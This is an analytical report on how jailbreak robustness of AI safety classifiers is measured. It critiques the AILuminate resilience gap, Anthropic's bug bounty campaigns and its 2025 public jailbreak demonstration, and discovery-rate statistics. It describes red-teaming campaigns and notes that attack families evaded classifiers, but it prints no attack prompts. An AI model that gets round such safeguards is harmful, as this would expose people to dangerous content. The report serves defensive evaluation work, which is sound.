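Developers choose their own attacks, questions and graders, which makes their figures hard to set side by side. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that produces benchmarks, has proposed a common test. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, first send a system 1,200 plain prompts covering 12 kinds of harm and record the share of responses that break no safety rule. They then apply every jailbreak tactic on their list to every prompt and measure the share again:

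resilience gap = safe share on plain prompts − safe share under attack.

Across 39 open-weight text models, the average share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. For five models that also accept images, it fell from 83.3% to 58.0%. These tests measure whole systems, so they don't measure how much a separate classifier would contribute.

The plain prompts provide a baseline, as a helpful-only model does in Anthropic's tests. The gap between the safe shares on plain prompts and under attack can be small because a system was already unsafe without an attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe share under attack, 52.9%. Some attacks also confuse a model into giving a safe response where the plain prompt had produced an unsafe one, which offsets some of the successful attacks when the gap is calculated.

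The average gap also depends on which tactics are included, because the benchmark weights them equally. Suppose one tactic lowers the safe share by 60 points and nine others lower it by 5 each. The average gap is 10.5 points. Dropping five of the weak tactics raises it to 16, with no change in the model. Goel and colleagues saw weak tactics dampen the average in their own results and concluded that the tactics tested should reflect those that attackers use.

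The grader's errors are a more serious problem. On 921 labelled items, which the team had altered with its attack tactics, the grader marked 17.1% of the unsafe responses as safe and 29.7% of the safe ones as unsafe. If those rates held for the 39 models under attack, the measured unsafe share of 39.9% would mean a true share of about 19%. That is roughly the share measured on plain prompts, so the grader's errors could in principle account for the entire average gap.

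The grader must wrongly flag a smaller share of safe responses on plain prompts, because a grader that marked 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe could not report an unsafe share of only 20.1%. Some of the gap therefore reflects a grader that wrongly flags more safe responses when the prompts are stranger. Attacks surely account for some of it too, since nearly every tactic lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points. But the average gap is much less certain than "19.8" suggests. Goel and colleagues say that the grader is less accurate than they want for a full release, and they call this version a draft. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* promised a more accurate grader in version 1.0, which was planned for early 2026.

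### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains only attacks written before the test, but a real attacker can study the defence and write new ones. After the 2025 results, Cunningham and colleagues re-examined the first-generation design and found two families of attacks that evaded it. This discovery could not change the design's score on the old test set, because the attacks in that set stayed the same.

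These attacks made the guarded model's answers less accurate, which a success rate also doesn't measure. The team tried two of them on harmless science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker would therefore get past the classifier but receive much less reliable answers. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the large difference between the two suggests to them that attackers can find versions that reduce accuracy less.

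Recorded human attacks have the same problem, since they become a fixed set when replayed. When Sharma and colleagues replayed the bounty queries against their improved classifiers, even fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the red-teamers had written those queries to beat the prototype, and the team warns that the result may not be representative because nobody had targeted the new system.

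Adding even a second message can change an attack's success rate. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that continue over several turns. The difference between the two success rates ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular red-teaming by people who are free to change their approach.

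## Calculating a discovery rate from a human red-teaming campaign

Human red-teamers invent attacks as they go, so a campaign has no fixed list of attacks for calculating the percentage blocked. In their campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues instead measure robustness mainly by the vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They count vulnerabilities from the reports that red-teamers choose to submit, and queries from logs of the red-teamers' messages. A red-teamer who finds a working attack and keeps it secret therefore lowers the published rate.

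### Recruiting and paying red-teamers

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a call for applicants that closed in August 2024, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 800 people applied. Sharma and colleagues, who published the results in 2025, used the language model Claude 3 Opus to score the applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. They invited 405 people, nearly all of whom had scored highly. Most said they had jailbroken models before, and some described themselves as full-time bug-bounty hunters.

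Only 183 of the 405 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. This threshold was easy to meet, because the prototype they were attacking refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. If it refused each query independently at that rate, someone who sent 15 ordinary questions would have had about a 99% chance of qualifying. The figure of 183 therefore counts people who used the system, some of whom may hardly have attacked it.

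Payment for a report depended on how many of the ten questions it answered. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering a survey about working hours. It also told the red-teamers how the defence was built, which many real attackers would have to work out for themselves.

The maximum payment rose in later programmes. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a programme that ended on 18 May 2025. Red-teamers from the first programme took part, and participants could then join a new programme for Claude Opus 4. The first two systems in the 2026 paper guarded these two models, so the two programmes probably supplied much of the paper's data. The top payment later reached $35,000, which is also the maximum in the rules of Anthropic's standing programme, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

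The standing programme pays only for "novel" universal jailbreaks. Red-teamers have little reason to report a variant of a known attack, so the count probably already excludes some duplicates. It could also exclude a distinct attack if the red-teamer who found it thinks it looks too familiar to earn a payment.

### Feedback and verification

For most of the first programme, red-teamers who submitted a report learned which of their answers had passed the half-detail mark, and could resubmit once. They did not see exact scores, but they still had more help than most real attackers would have. Feedback should make vulnerabilities easier to find, so a rate from a campaign with feedback probably overstates how often attackers without it would succeed.

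Sharma and colleagues also required the message IDs that Anthropic's systems had assigned to the exchanges. If at least two answers in a report passed, they used the IDs to retrieve and regrade the original text. This stopped anyone from earning money with an invented or edited answer. In their later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues also required participants to document how they developed an attack and estimate how long it took.

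### The four campaigns in the 2026 paper

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in this way. Dividing their counts gives:

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 |
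| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Red-teamers found more than twice as many vulnerabilities in the cascade as in the exchange classifier, but they also sent the cascade about 2.5 times as many queries. In each campaign, they found roughly one vulnerability per 113,000 queries.

Dividing vulnerabilities found by queries made assumes that the last thousand queries are as likely to reveal a vulnerability as the first thousand, which is doubtful. Red-teamers learn how a system behaves, which should make later queries more productive, but they may also find the easiest attacks first. A short campaign and a long one could therefore give different rates for the same system.

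The rates in the paper agree with its counts, apart from a difference in the last digit for the cascade that rounding can explain. One comparison in the paper is slightly wrong. Its introduction claims "2.2x fewer" high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the first-generation design, but the ratio is

(13 / 695) / (2 / 226) ≈ 2.11.

The query totals are rounded to the nearest thousand, which could move this ratio only as far as 2.12 and doesn't change the order of the systems. Anthropic's plain-language post on the paper gives the reduction as "more than half", which is correct for the discovery rate, since it fell by 53%.

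The paper's abstract also changed its unit of red-teaming effort from queries to hours. An earlier version, written when the cascade was the team's best system, cited "over 560K queries". The published version, which describes the final system, cites "over 1,700 hours". Both report that no attack got answers to all eight questions. The final system faced about a third as many queries as the cascade, but readers cannot tell this from the abstracts alone.

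### Which queries count

Cunningham and colleagues counted a user's queries only if the classifier had refused more than 5% of them, so the query totals leave out some participants.

Their reason was that some people might join a bounty programme to get free use of a model. Participants in the earlier campaigns received credits to pay for their queries. In the later ones, they got an alias for the model that they could use without spending credits. Anthropic's current rules allow participants to use the free alias only for authorised red-teaming, but someone could still use it to write software. The classifier would rarely refuse that person's queries, so the filter would exclude them. Without a filter, thousands of harmless programming questions would be included in the denominator and make the defence look more robust.

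The filter is a problem because it depends on the classifier under test. In a hypothetical example, two users each send the same queries to two systems, one with a strict classifier and one with a more selective one. User A finds one vulnerability in each system, and user B finds none.

| | Strict classifier | Selective classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User A: 20,000 queries | refuses 8%, so all count | refuses 6%, so all count |
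| User B: 30,000 queries | refuses 7%, so all count | refuses 4%, so none count |
| Queries in the denominator | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Rate per thousand queries | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The strict classifier appears 2.5 times as robust, although the same people sent the same queries and found the same number of vulnerabilities.

Which rate is more accurate depends on what user B was doing. If B was a chemistry student asking for coursework help, the strict classifier gets credit for withstanding 30,000 queries that were never attacks. But B may have been a careful red-teamer who approached the forbidden questions through innocent-looking ones, in which case the selective classifier loses credit for 30,000 queries of real red-teaming. The filter can't distinguish between these cases because it uses only the share of queries refused.

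A successful attacker's queries can also drop out of the denominator. Someone who finds a reliable way past the classifier and uses it thousands of times will lower their refusal rate. If it falls to 5% or below, none of their queries count, including the early failures. The rule covers only queries, so the vulnerability they found would presumably stay in the numerator, which would make the defence look less robust than it is.

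Cunningham and colleagues publish only the filtered totals, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much the filter changed each rate or whether it favoured the newer systems. Publishing the unfiltered totals too would show the size of the effect. Alternatively, they could run one fixed classifier over the logs of all four campaigns and use its refusals to decide which users to count, so that the filter would treat a user the same way whichever system they attacked.

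### Turning logs into hours

Logs record when someone sent a query, but not how long they spent thinking about it. To estimate hours, Sharma and colleagues divided time into buckets of equal length and counted a red-teamer as active in any bucket with at least one query:

estimated hours = bucket length in hours × number of active buckets.

The estimate depends heavily on bucket length. Suppose someone sends queries at 10:00, 10:02, 10:12, 10:14 and 10:40, so the session lasted at least 40 minutes. With five-minute buckets, three are active and the estimate is 15 minutes. With 15-minute buckets, two are active and the estimate is 30 minutes. With 30-minute buckets, the estimate is an hour.

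Sharma and colleagues chose the bucket length by surveying red-teamers during the programme. They paid each respondent $50 and told them that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. They then found the bucket length that best matched the hours reported by 69 respondents and applied it to everyone's logs. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is therefore cautious, since 3,000 is just below the interval.

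The interval is wide because 69 people are a small sample and their habits differ. The team used a bootstrap. They drew 100,000 new samples from the original respondents, with repeats allowed, and redid the calculation for each one. Normally the middle 90% of the results would serve as a 90% interval.

They then checked whether such intervals were wide enough. They randomly split the respondents into 45 people for choosing the bucket length and 24 for testing it, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The interval had to cover 99.9% of the bootstrap results to contain the test group's reported total in 90% of the splits, so an ordinary bootstrap interval would have been much too narrow.

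However, the check can't detect an error that all respondents share. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may overstate their hours. If everyone had reported 50% more than they worked, the true total would be about 3,150 hours, which is below the interval's lower bound.

Automated queries inflate query counts more than hours. A script that sends 1,000 queries in five minutes adds 1,000 to the query count but at most a couple of buckets to the time. When the team excluded queries that arrived much faster than anyone could send them by hand, the mean estimate changed by less than 150 hours, or about 3%.

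For the final system of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, using the same general method but with five-minute buckets. They give no uncertainty interval. The estimate corresponds to 20,832 active buckets averaging 9.5 queries each, or one query every 32 seconds. That is fast for people writing prompts by hand, so scripts may have sent some of the queries.

Five-minute buckets also leave out any longer stretch that a red-teamer spends planning an attack or reading about chemistry. The 4,720 hours include such time to the extent that the survey respondents reported it. The two totals therefore measure effort differently. Dividing one by the other gives 37%, and the final system may have received a larger share than that of the effort that the first programme did.

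### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic also let anyone attack its classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demonstration used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers for chemical weapons, and participants had to get answers to eight questions, arranged as levels. An automated grader helped the attackers by telling them whether each answer passed. Anthropic also helped them by leaving the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas a developer that noticed a new attack on a real product could update its classifiers before the attacker had finished.

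No one passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team, did so in the last two days. According to Anthropic's update of 13 February, one of the four had a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because it needed changes between questions and parts of the answer to the last question. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the demonstration, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

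Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. According to a footnote, the 339 are only those who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, sending more than 800,000 chats over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, HackerOne, which ran the bounty platform, gives the total as "more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants", which makes it sound as if only 339 people took part.

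Anthropic wanted to know how the system did against people with jailbreaking experience, and the filter is reasonable for that purpose. The 339 people it kept sent an average of about 885 chats each, while everyone else averaged about 37, so most of the others probably tried it briefly and left. But the filter selects people by whether they succeeded. If someone sent 5,000 chats and never passed the first question, that would be good evidence that the defence works, and the filter would exclude all of those chats.

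The choice of who counts and what counts as a success changes the discovery rate by a factor of more than ten:

| Participants counted | Chats | Rate with one universal jailbreak | Rate with all four winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those who passed a question | 300,000 | 0.0033 per thousand | 0.0133 per thousand |
| Everyone | 800,000 | 0.0013 per thousand | 0.0050 per thousand |

The last figure matches the rate of 0.005 for the final 2026 system, but the two are not comparable. The 2026 rate counts attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, while the four winners got answers to all eight, in some cases with several strategies. Two other participants passed the seventh question but not the eighth, so the count could have been higher under the 2026 threshold.

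The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the affected users resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two who had stopped at the eighth question, so these errors probably had little effect on the number of winners.

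Anthropic's 2026 post reports one universal jailbreak from a "bug bounty program" for the first-generation classifiers. Sharma and colleagues counted none in the first invited programme, so that jailbreak is probably the one from this demonstration.

The total effort is also somewhat uncertain. The Decoder (2025) quotes a post of 9 February in which Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that someone had passed all eight levels after a total of about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Anthropic's final update gives nearly the same totals for the whole demonstration, which continued until the following day. Leike may have been counting a different group of users, or Anthropic may have reused his totals without adding the last day's chats. If Anthropic reused them, the true denominator is larger and the rates for the 339 participants are slightly too high.

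## Choosing the denominator: queries, hours, people or reports

Anthropic's final 2026 system has a rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, based on one vulnerability found in a red-teaming campaign of about 198,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the campaign took 1,736 hours, so the same finding can be reported as 0.58 per thousand hours, or as one per campaign. The hourly figure is about 114 times as large as the query figure because the red-teamers averaged about 114 queries an hour.

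### What each denominator holds constant

Dividing security failures by exposure has a precedent in reliability engineering. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, work they called tentative, Littlewood and colleagues (1993) suggested treating a security breach as the counterpart of a system failure. One difficulty is that a machine wears out with use, whereas a classifier that nobody attacks for a month has not been tested at all, so an evaluator has to divide by some measure of attack effort.

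Dividing by queries treats every message as an equal chance to break the system. This suits a developer, who can count queries from logs and wants to compare campaigns of different sizes. Dividing by hours treats everyone's time as equally productive, and suits someone who wants to know how long an attacker would have to keep trying. A rate per person suits someone who can guess how many people will attack a product. A rate per report helps bounty programme staff estimate how many submissions they will check for each real vulnerability. A developer planning repairs needs the raw count for a campaign, although it holds only the rules constant.

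Readers cannot always tell a rate's denominator from its name. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines "Discovery Rate" as unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. With an automated attacker, faster hardware would raise that rate even if the defence stayed the same.

### Anthropic's case for queries

Cunningham and colleagues used queries as the denominator because their campaigns varied in size, from 198,000 to 695,000 queries. They expect their other measures, including the number of vulnerabilities and the shortest time anyone took to find one, to depend much more on the volume of red-teaming than the per-query rate does.

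More attacks will usually find more vulnerabilities, and the shortest discovery time falls as the number of discoveries rises. Suppose a successful attack takes 30 hours to develop on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times. The expected shortest time is 30 hours if red-teamers find one vulnerability, but 30 / 13, or about 2.3 hours, if they find 13, although the average attack is just as hard to develop. The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours, the highest minimum of the four systems. But the five found in the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, so the higher minimum is weak evidence that the final system was harder to break.

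*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) independently argues for counting queries when comparing automated attacks. Every attack has to query the target model, while only some use a second model to write prompts. Providers limit how many queries a customer can send, and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. Finally, anyone can count queries, whereas outsiders can only estimate how much computation a commercial model uses.

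Their results also show that the number of queries can change which attack succeeds more often. On one small open-weight model, an attack that used a language model to search for prompts succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests within five queries per request, compared with 43.5% for an attack that tried random variations. Within 100 queries per request, the random variations succeeded on 96.0% and the language-model search on 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

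He and colleagues gave every attack the same maximum number of queries in advance. Cunningham and colleagues let campaigns run to different lengths and afterwards divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries, which corrects for size only if vulnerabilities accumulate in proportion to queries. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, avoids that assumption by plotting the probability of having found a jailbreak against the number of strategies tried. It summarises the curve by the area under it. Suppose the first of ten strategies works on half of the tasks and none works on the rest. Adding up the curve's height at each strategy gives 5. If only the tenth strategy works on that half, the total is 0.5, although the final success rate is 50% in both cases.

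### Queries of unequal value

If one red-teamer in the final campaign had run a script that sent another 198,000 useless queries, the discovery rate would have halved, from 0.0051 to 0.0025 per thousand queries, with no change in the classifier. At 1,000 queries every five minutes, the script would have finished in 16.5 hours, so the hourly rate would have dropped only from 0.576 to 0.571 per thousand hours.

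Anthropic's filter leaves out users whom the classifier rarely refuses. If the script kept resending a blocked prompt, the classifier would refuse close to 100% of its queries, so the filter would not remove them.

A strict classifier can also lead people to send more queries. Suppose a red-teamer needs ten seconds to move on from a blocked prompt and a minute to read an answer. They will send 180 prompts an hour if the classifier blocks 80% of them, and 90 if it blocks 40%. If they find one vulnerability in 100 hours with either classifier, the stricter one will have half as many vulnerabilities found per query.

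The term "query" is also ambiguous. An attack spread over ten messages may count as ten queries, while the same attack in one long prompt counts as one. He et al. avoid some of this ambiguity by counting every response that the target model generates, even when several come from a single request.

A query count also leaves out work done elsewhere. He and colleagues tested automated search methods. The one that needed the fewest queries to the target model, an average of 3.9 per request, relied heavily on a second model to prepare its prompts. A human expert can similarly develop an attack on another system and send only the finished version, which counts as one query, the same as a novice's first guess. The experts who found universal jailbreaks of the cascade worked outside the bounty programme, so the published rate includes neither their queries nor their discoveries.

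### How few queries can change a ranking

The cascade has a slightly lower discovery rate than the exchange classifier, at 0.00878 per thousand queries compared with 0.00885. The rates would be equal if

5 / *x* = 2 / 226,

where *x* is the cascade's query total in thousands. This gives *x* = 565, so removing just over 4,000 of the cascade's 569,000 queries, or 0.7%, would put the exchange classifier ahead.

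A script could send that many in about 20 minutes. Five people would also send enough if they were as active as the 339 participants counted in the February 2025 demonstration, who averaged 885 chats each. If the filter had excluded five more such users from the cascade's total, the order of the two rates would have reversed. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly describe the rates as matching, but their table prints both to five decimal places, which makes the difference look meaningful.

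The other gaps are harder to close by recounting queries. The first-generation design would need another 774,000 queries without a new vulnerability, more than doubling its total, to match the exchange classifier's rate. The final system would still rank first unless its query count fell by more than 40%. These margins account only for mistakes in counting queries, not for chance, which also matters when a rate is based on one or two vulnerabilities.

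### Hours, people and reports

Hours are less sensitive to scripts than queries are, but they vary in value too. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *Security intrusion process*, studied attacks on computer systems and suggested that attackers go through three phases. They rarely succeed while learning, succeed much more often while using standard attacks, and succeed less often once they have to invent new ones. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches occurred at a constant rate per hour.

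If red-teamers get better at finding vulnerabilities with experience, the same total number of hours can give very different results depending on how many people share them. Suppose each person finds nothing in their first ten hours and then averages one vulnerability per 200 hours. A hundred people who spend ten hours each will find none, while twenty people who spend 50 hours each will find four on average, although both groups work 1,000 hours in total.

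An hour in a red-teaming campaign may also be more productive than an hour of a real attacker's time, because a real attacker risks losing their account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving red-teamers' accounts open but telling them when the developer would have banned them, and adding a time penalty for each such ban. A separate team would work out how large the penalty should be.

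Rates per person depend most on who counts as a participant. Anthropic found one universal jailbreak in the February 2025 demonstration:

| Participants counted | Per thousand chats | Per thousand hours | Per thousand people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 339 who passed a question | 0.0033 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| All 13,960 | 0.0013 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Including everyone lowers the rate per person by a factor of 41, but the rates per chat and per hour by a factor of only 2.7, because most of the extra people made only a brief attempt.

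A rate per report depends on what red-teamers choose to submit. In the first bounty programme (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the nine reports with answers to more than six questions were 11% of the 85 that the team graded, or 8% of all 113. Payment rules also affect this share. For the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues cut the rewards for attacks that got fewer questions answered. Red-teamers then had less reason to submit weak attacks, so a larger share of reports could have succeeded even against an equally strong classifier.

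### Conversions that the published data do not allow

Cunningham and colleagues give total hours only for the final system, and they don't give the number of participants or reports for any of the four. Readers can therefore compare all four systems per query, but not per hour, person or report.

Estimating hours for the other systems from the final system's 114 queries an hour would assume that red-teamers worked at the same speed in every campaign. But participants in the earlier campaigns spent credits on queries. Those attacking the cascade and the final system did not, so they may have sent queries more freely. In the February 2025 demonstration, the 339 participants averaged about 81 chats an hour.

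If red-teamers had attacked the exchange classifier at 81 queries an hour and the cascade at 114, the campaigns would have taken about 2,790 and 4,990 hours, giving 0.72 and 1.00 vulnerabilities per thousand hours. The two systems would still be nearly equal per query, but the cascade's rate per hour would be about 40% higher. The true speeds may differ in the other direction, and we can't tell without the missing totals.

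Sharma and colleagues give the first bounty programme's results in people, reports and hours, so its nine strongest reports can't be converted into a rate per query to compare with the 2026 figures.

### Why a discovery rate is not a failure rate

A discovery rate counts an attack once, when someone first finds it, while a failure rate counts every harmful request that gets a harmful answer, including later uses of the same attack. Anthropic blurs this distinction in its post on the 2026 system. It claims the system has the "lowest successful attack rate" of any approach it has tested. It also says the exchange classifier cut "successful jailbreaking attempts" by more than half, but that reduction was in vulnerabilities found per query. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many individual attempts succeeded.

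The two rates diverge once people share a jailbreak. Suppose a share *q* of harmful requests uses a known jailbreak that succeeds with probability *a*, and the rest succeed with probability *b*. Then

failure rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

An attack that answers six of eight questions has *a* = 75%. If *b* is 0.5%, the failure rate changes as follows:

| Harmful requests that use the shared jailbreak | Failure rate |
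| --- | --- |
| None | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 38% |

The discovery rate from the original campaign is the same in every row. It helps estimate how soon a jailbreak might appear, if real attackers resemble the red-teamers. At 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries, a million attack queries a month would produce about five. The resulting harm depends on how widely the finders share the jailbreaks and how quickly the developer responds.

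Clymer and colleagues used illustrative numbers to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The modelled risk rose quickly, then levelled off at a higher value. It took three months to cross the hypothetical developer's limit because the people in the model needed time to carry out a harmful project. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt such projects. If a public jailbreak attracted new attackers, the developer would have less time.

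Clymer and colleagues propose that evaluators plot, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests they have got the model to fulfil against the time they have spent. If someone spends 30 hours without success and then gets six answers in ten minutes, the curve stays flat and then rises steeply. A discovery rate would count one vulnerability and leave out how easy the later answers were to get.

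The right denominator depends on what a reader wants to know:

| Question | Denominator |
| --- | --- |
| Which of two systems held up better, when one received more attacks? | Queries, with scripted and repeated ones listed separately |
| How long would someone have to keep trying? | Hours, separated by level of experience |
| How many of the people who try will succeed? | People, with a stated rule for who counts |
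| How many submissions must staff check for each real vulnerability? | Reports |
| How many weaknesses need repair? | None: the raw count of distinct vulnerabilities in the campaign |
| How much would an attacker have to spend? | Dollars, as in the test by Timm and colleagues |
| How often will harmful requests succeed once a jailbreak is public? | Harmful requests, including repeated uses of the same attack |

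## Uncertainty when only a few vulnerabilities are found

Testing found only one vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 system. A second would have doubled its rate to 0.010 per thousand queries, slightly worse than the exchange classifier's 0.0088, and finding none would have made the rate zero. A rate based on so few findings needs an interval showing which underlying rates could plausibly have produced it. Cunningham and colleagues report their four rates without intervals. The intervals, tests and campaign sizes below are new calculations from their published counts.

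### Exact intervals for a discovery rate

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a campaign should find *λ* vulnerabilities on average, the probability that it finds exactly *k* is

*λ*^*k* × e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

Suppose a system's true rate is 0.01 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A campaign of 198,000 queries should then find 1.98 on average, but it will find none 14% of the time, one 27%, two 27%, and three or more 32%. The same defence could easily get a measured rate of zero in one campaign and 0.015 in the next.

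An exact 95% interval works backwards from the count. Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues (2022), in *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, describe the method for relapses of neurological disease. The lower limit is the value of *λ* at which *k* or more events would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which *k* or fewer would. For one event, these limits are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing them by the exposure, here thousands of queries, gives an interval for the rate:

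| System | Vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation design | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

A spreadsheet can calculate the limits from the chi-squared distribution. The lower limit is half the distribution's 2.5% point with 2*k* degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half its 97.5% point with 2*k* + 2 degrees of freedom. *A longitudinal study of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence in a random sample* uses the same formula for infection rates.

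The final system's upper limit is about 220 times its lower limit and well above the rate measured for the first-generation design. All four intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a clear difference, so comparing the systems requires a direct test.

### Testing whether one rate is lower than another

Vaccine trials face the same problem, since they compare small numbers of infections in groups observed for different lengths of time. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* (Wei, Wang and Yin, 2022) describes a method that takes the total number of cases as given and analyses how they divide between the groups.

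Suppose the final system is exactly as easy to break as the first-generation design. The two received 893,000 queries between them, and the final system received 22.2% of these. Each of the 14 vulnerabilities then had a 22.2% chance of turning up in the final system's campaign. The probability that at most one did is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15.

This is a one-sided p-value because it counts only results that favour the newer system. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

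The exact test is cautious with small counts. In simulations by Wei and colleagues with 20 cases in total, exact 95% intervals contained the true value 97.9% of the time on average. They suggest that a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, can give narrower intervals when there are fewer than 60 cases. The table gives both versions for each newer system against the first-generation design:

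| Newer system | Its share of the vulnerabilities | Its share of the queries | Exact p | Mid-p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange classifier | 2 of 15 | 24.5% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 of 18 | 45.0% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Final system | 1 of 14 | 22.2% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

None of the three differences is significant. The cascade's measured rate is higher than the final system's, but its difference comes closest to significance because its campaign was nearly three times as long.

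Combining the three newer systems gives a stronger result. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first-generation design (exact p = 0.045). Combining them makes some sense because all three use exchange classifiers, and the result is probably the paper's best statistical evidence that reading the answer together with the prompt helps. However, this grouping was chosen after the results were known, and trying enough groupings is likely to produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The test also accounts only for chance, and Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a fair comparison needs more than that.

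The final system's rate is 73% lower than the first-generation design's, and Wei and colleagues' method gives an exact 95% interval from 99% lower to 80% higher. For a COVID-19 vaccine, US regulators wanted an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower limit of its interval above 30%. The final system would meet only the first requirement. This comparison has 14 cases, whereas one of the vaccine trials that Wei and colleagues use as an example had 170.

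A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the system failed to improve. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a result is under one hypothesis as under another. If the final system's true rate equalled the first generation's measured rate, the campaign would be expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average and would have a 9% chance of finding exactly one. At half that rate, the chance would be 29%. The result is therefore about 3.2 times as probable if the rate halved as if it stayed the same, which is modest evidence of improvement.

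Even if red-teamers had found no vulnerabilities in the final system, the p-value would have been 0.778^13, or about 0.04, so the campaign could not have produced much stronger evidence.

### When red-teamers find nothing

When a campaign finds no vulnerabilities, the interval for the rate has only an upper limit. A campaign that finds *λ* vulnerabilities on average has probability e^(−*λ*) of finding none, which is 5% when *λ* is about 3. The upper 95% limit on the rate is therefore about 3 divided by the exposure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Because this limit is one-sided, the two-sided intervals in the first table would use 3.7 instead of 3.

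Sharma and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours of red-teaming, so the upper limit is 3 / 4.72, or 0.64 universal jailbreaks per thousand hours, which is one per 1,570 hours. The estimate of hours has an interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.40 per thousand hours. Cunningham and colleagues found none in 1,736 hours of testing their final 2026 system, which gives a limit of 1.7 per thousand hours, or one per 580 hours.

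The two limits also refer to different events, because in 2025 a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions on one list, and in 2026 to all eight on another.

Even if the definitions were identical, the smaller limit would not mean that the 2025 prototype was more secure. When nobody finds anything, the limit depends only on the exposure, so comparing 0.64 with 1.7 just compares the lengths of the campaigns. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare medical interventions can lead to incoherent conclusions.

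The rule also does not cover attackers who differ from the red-teamers. For the cascade, the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, which gives an upper limit of 0.0053 per thousand queries. The universal jailbreaks that outside experts found do not contradict this limit, because it applies only to people like the participants using similar methods.

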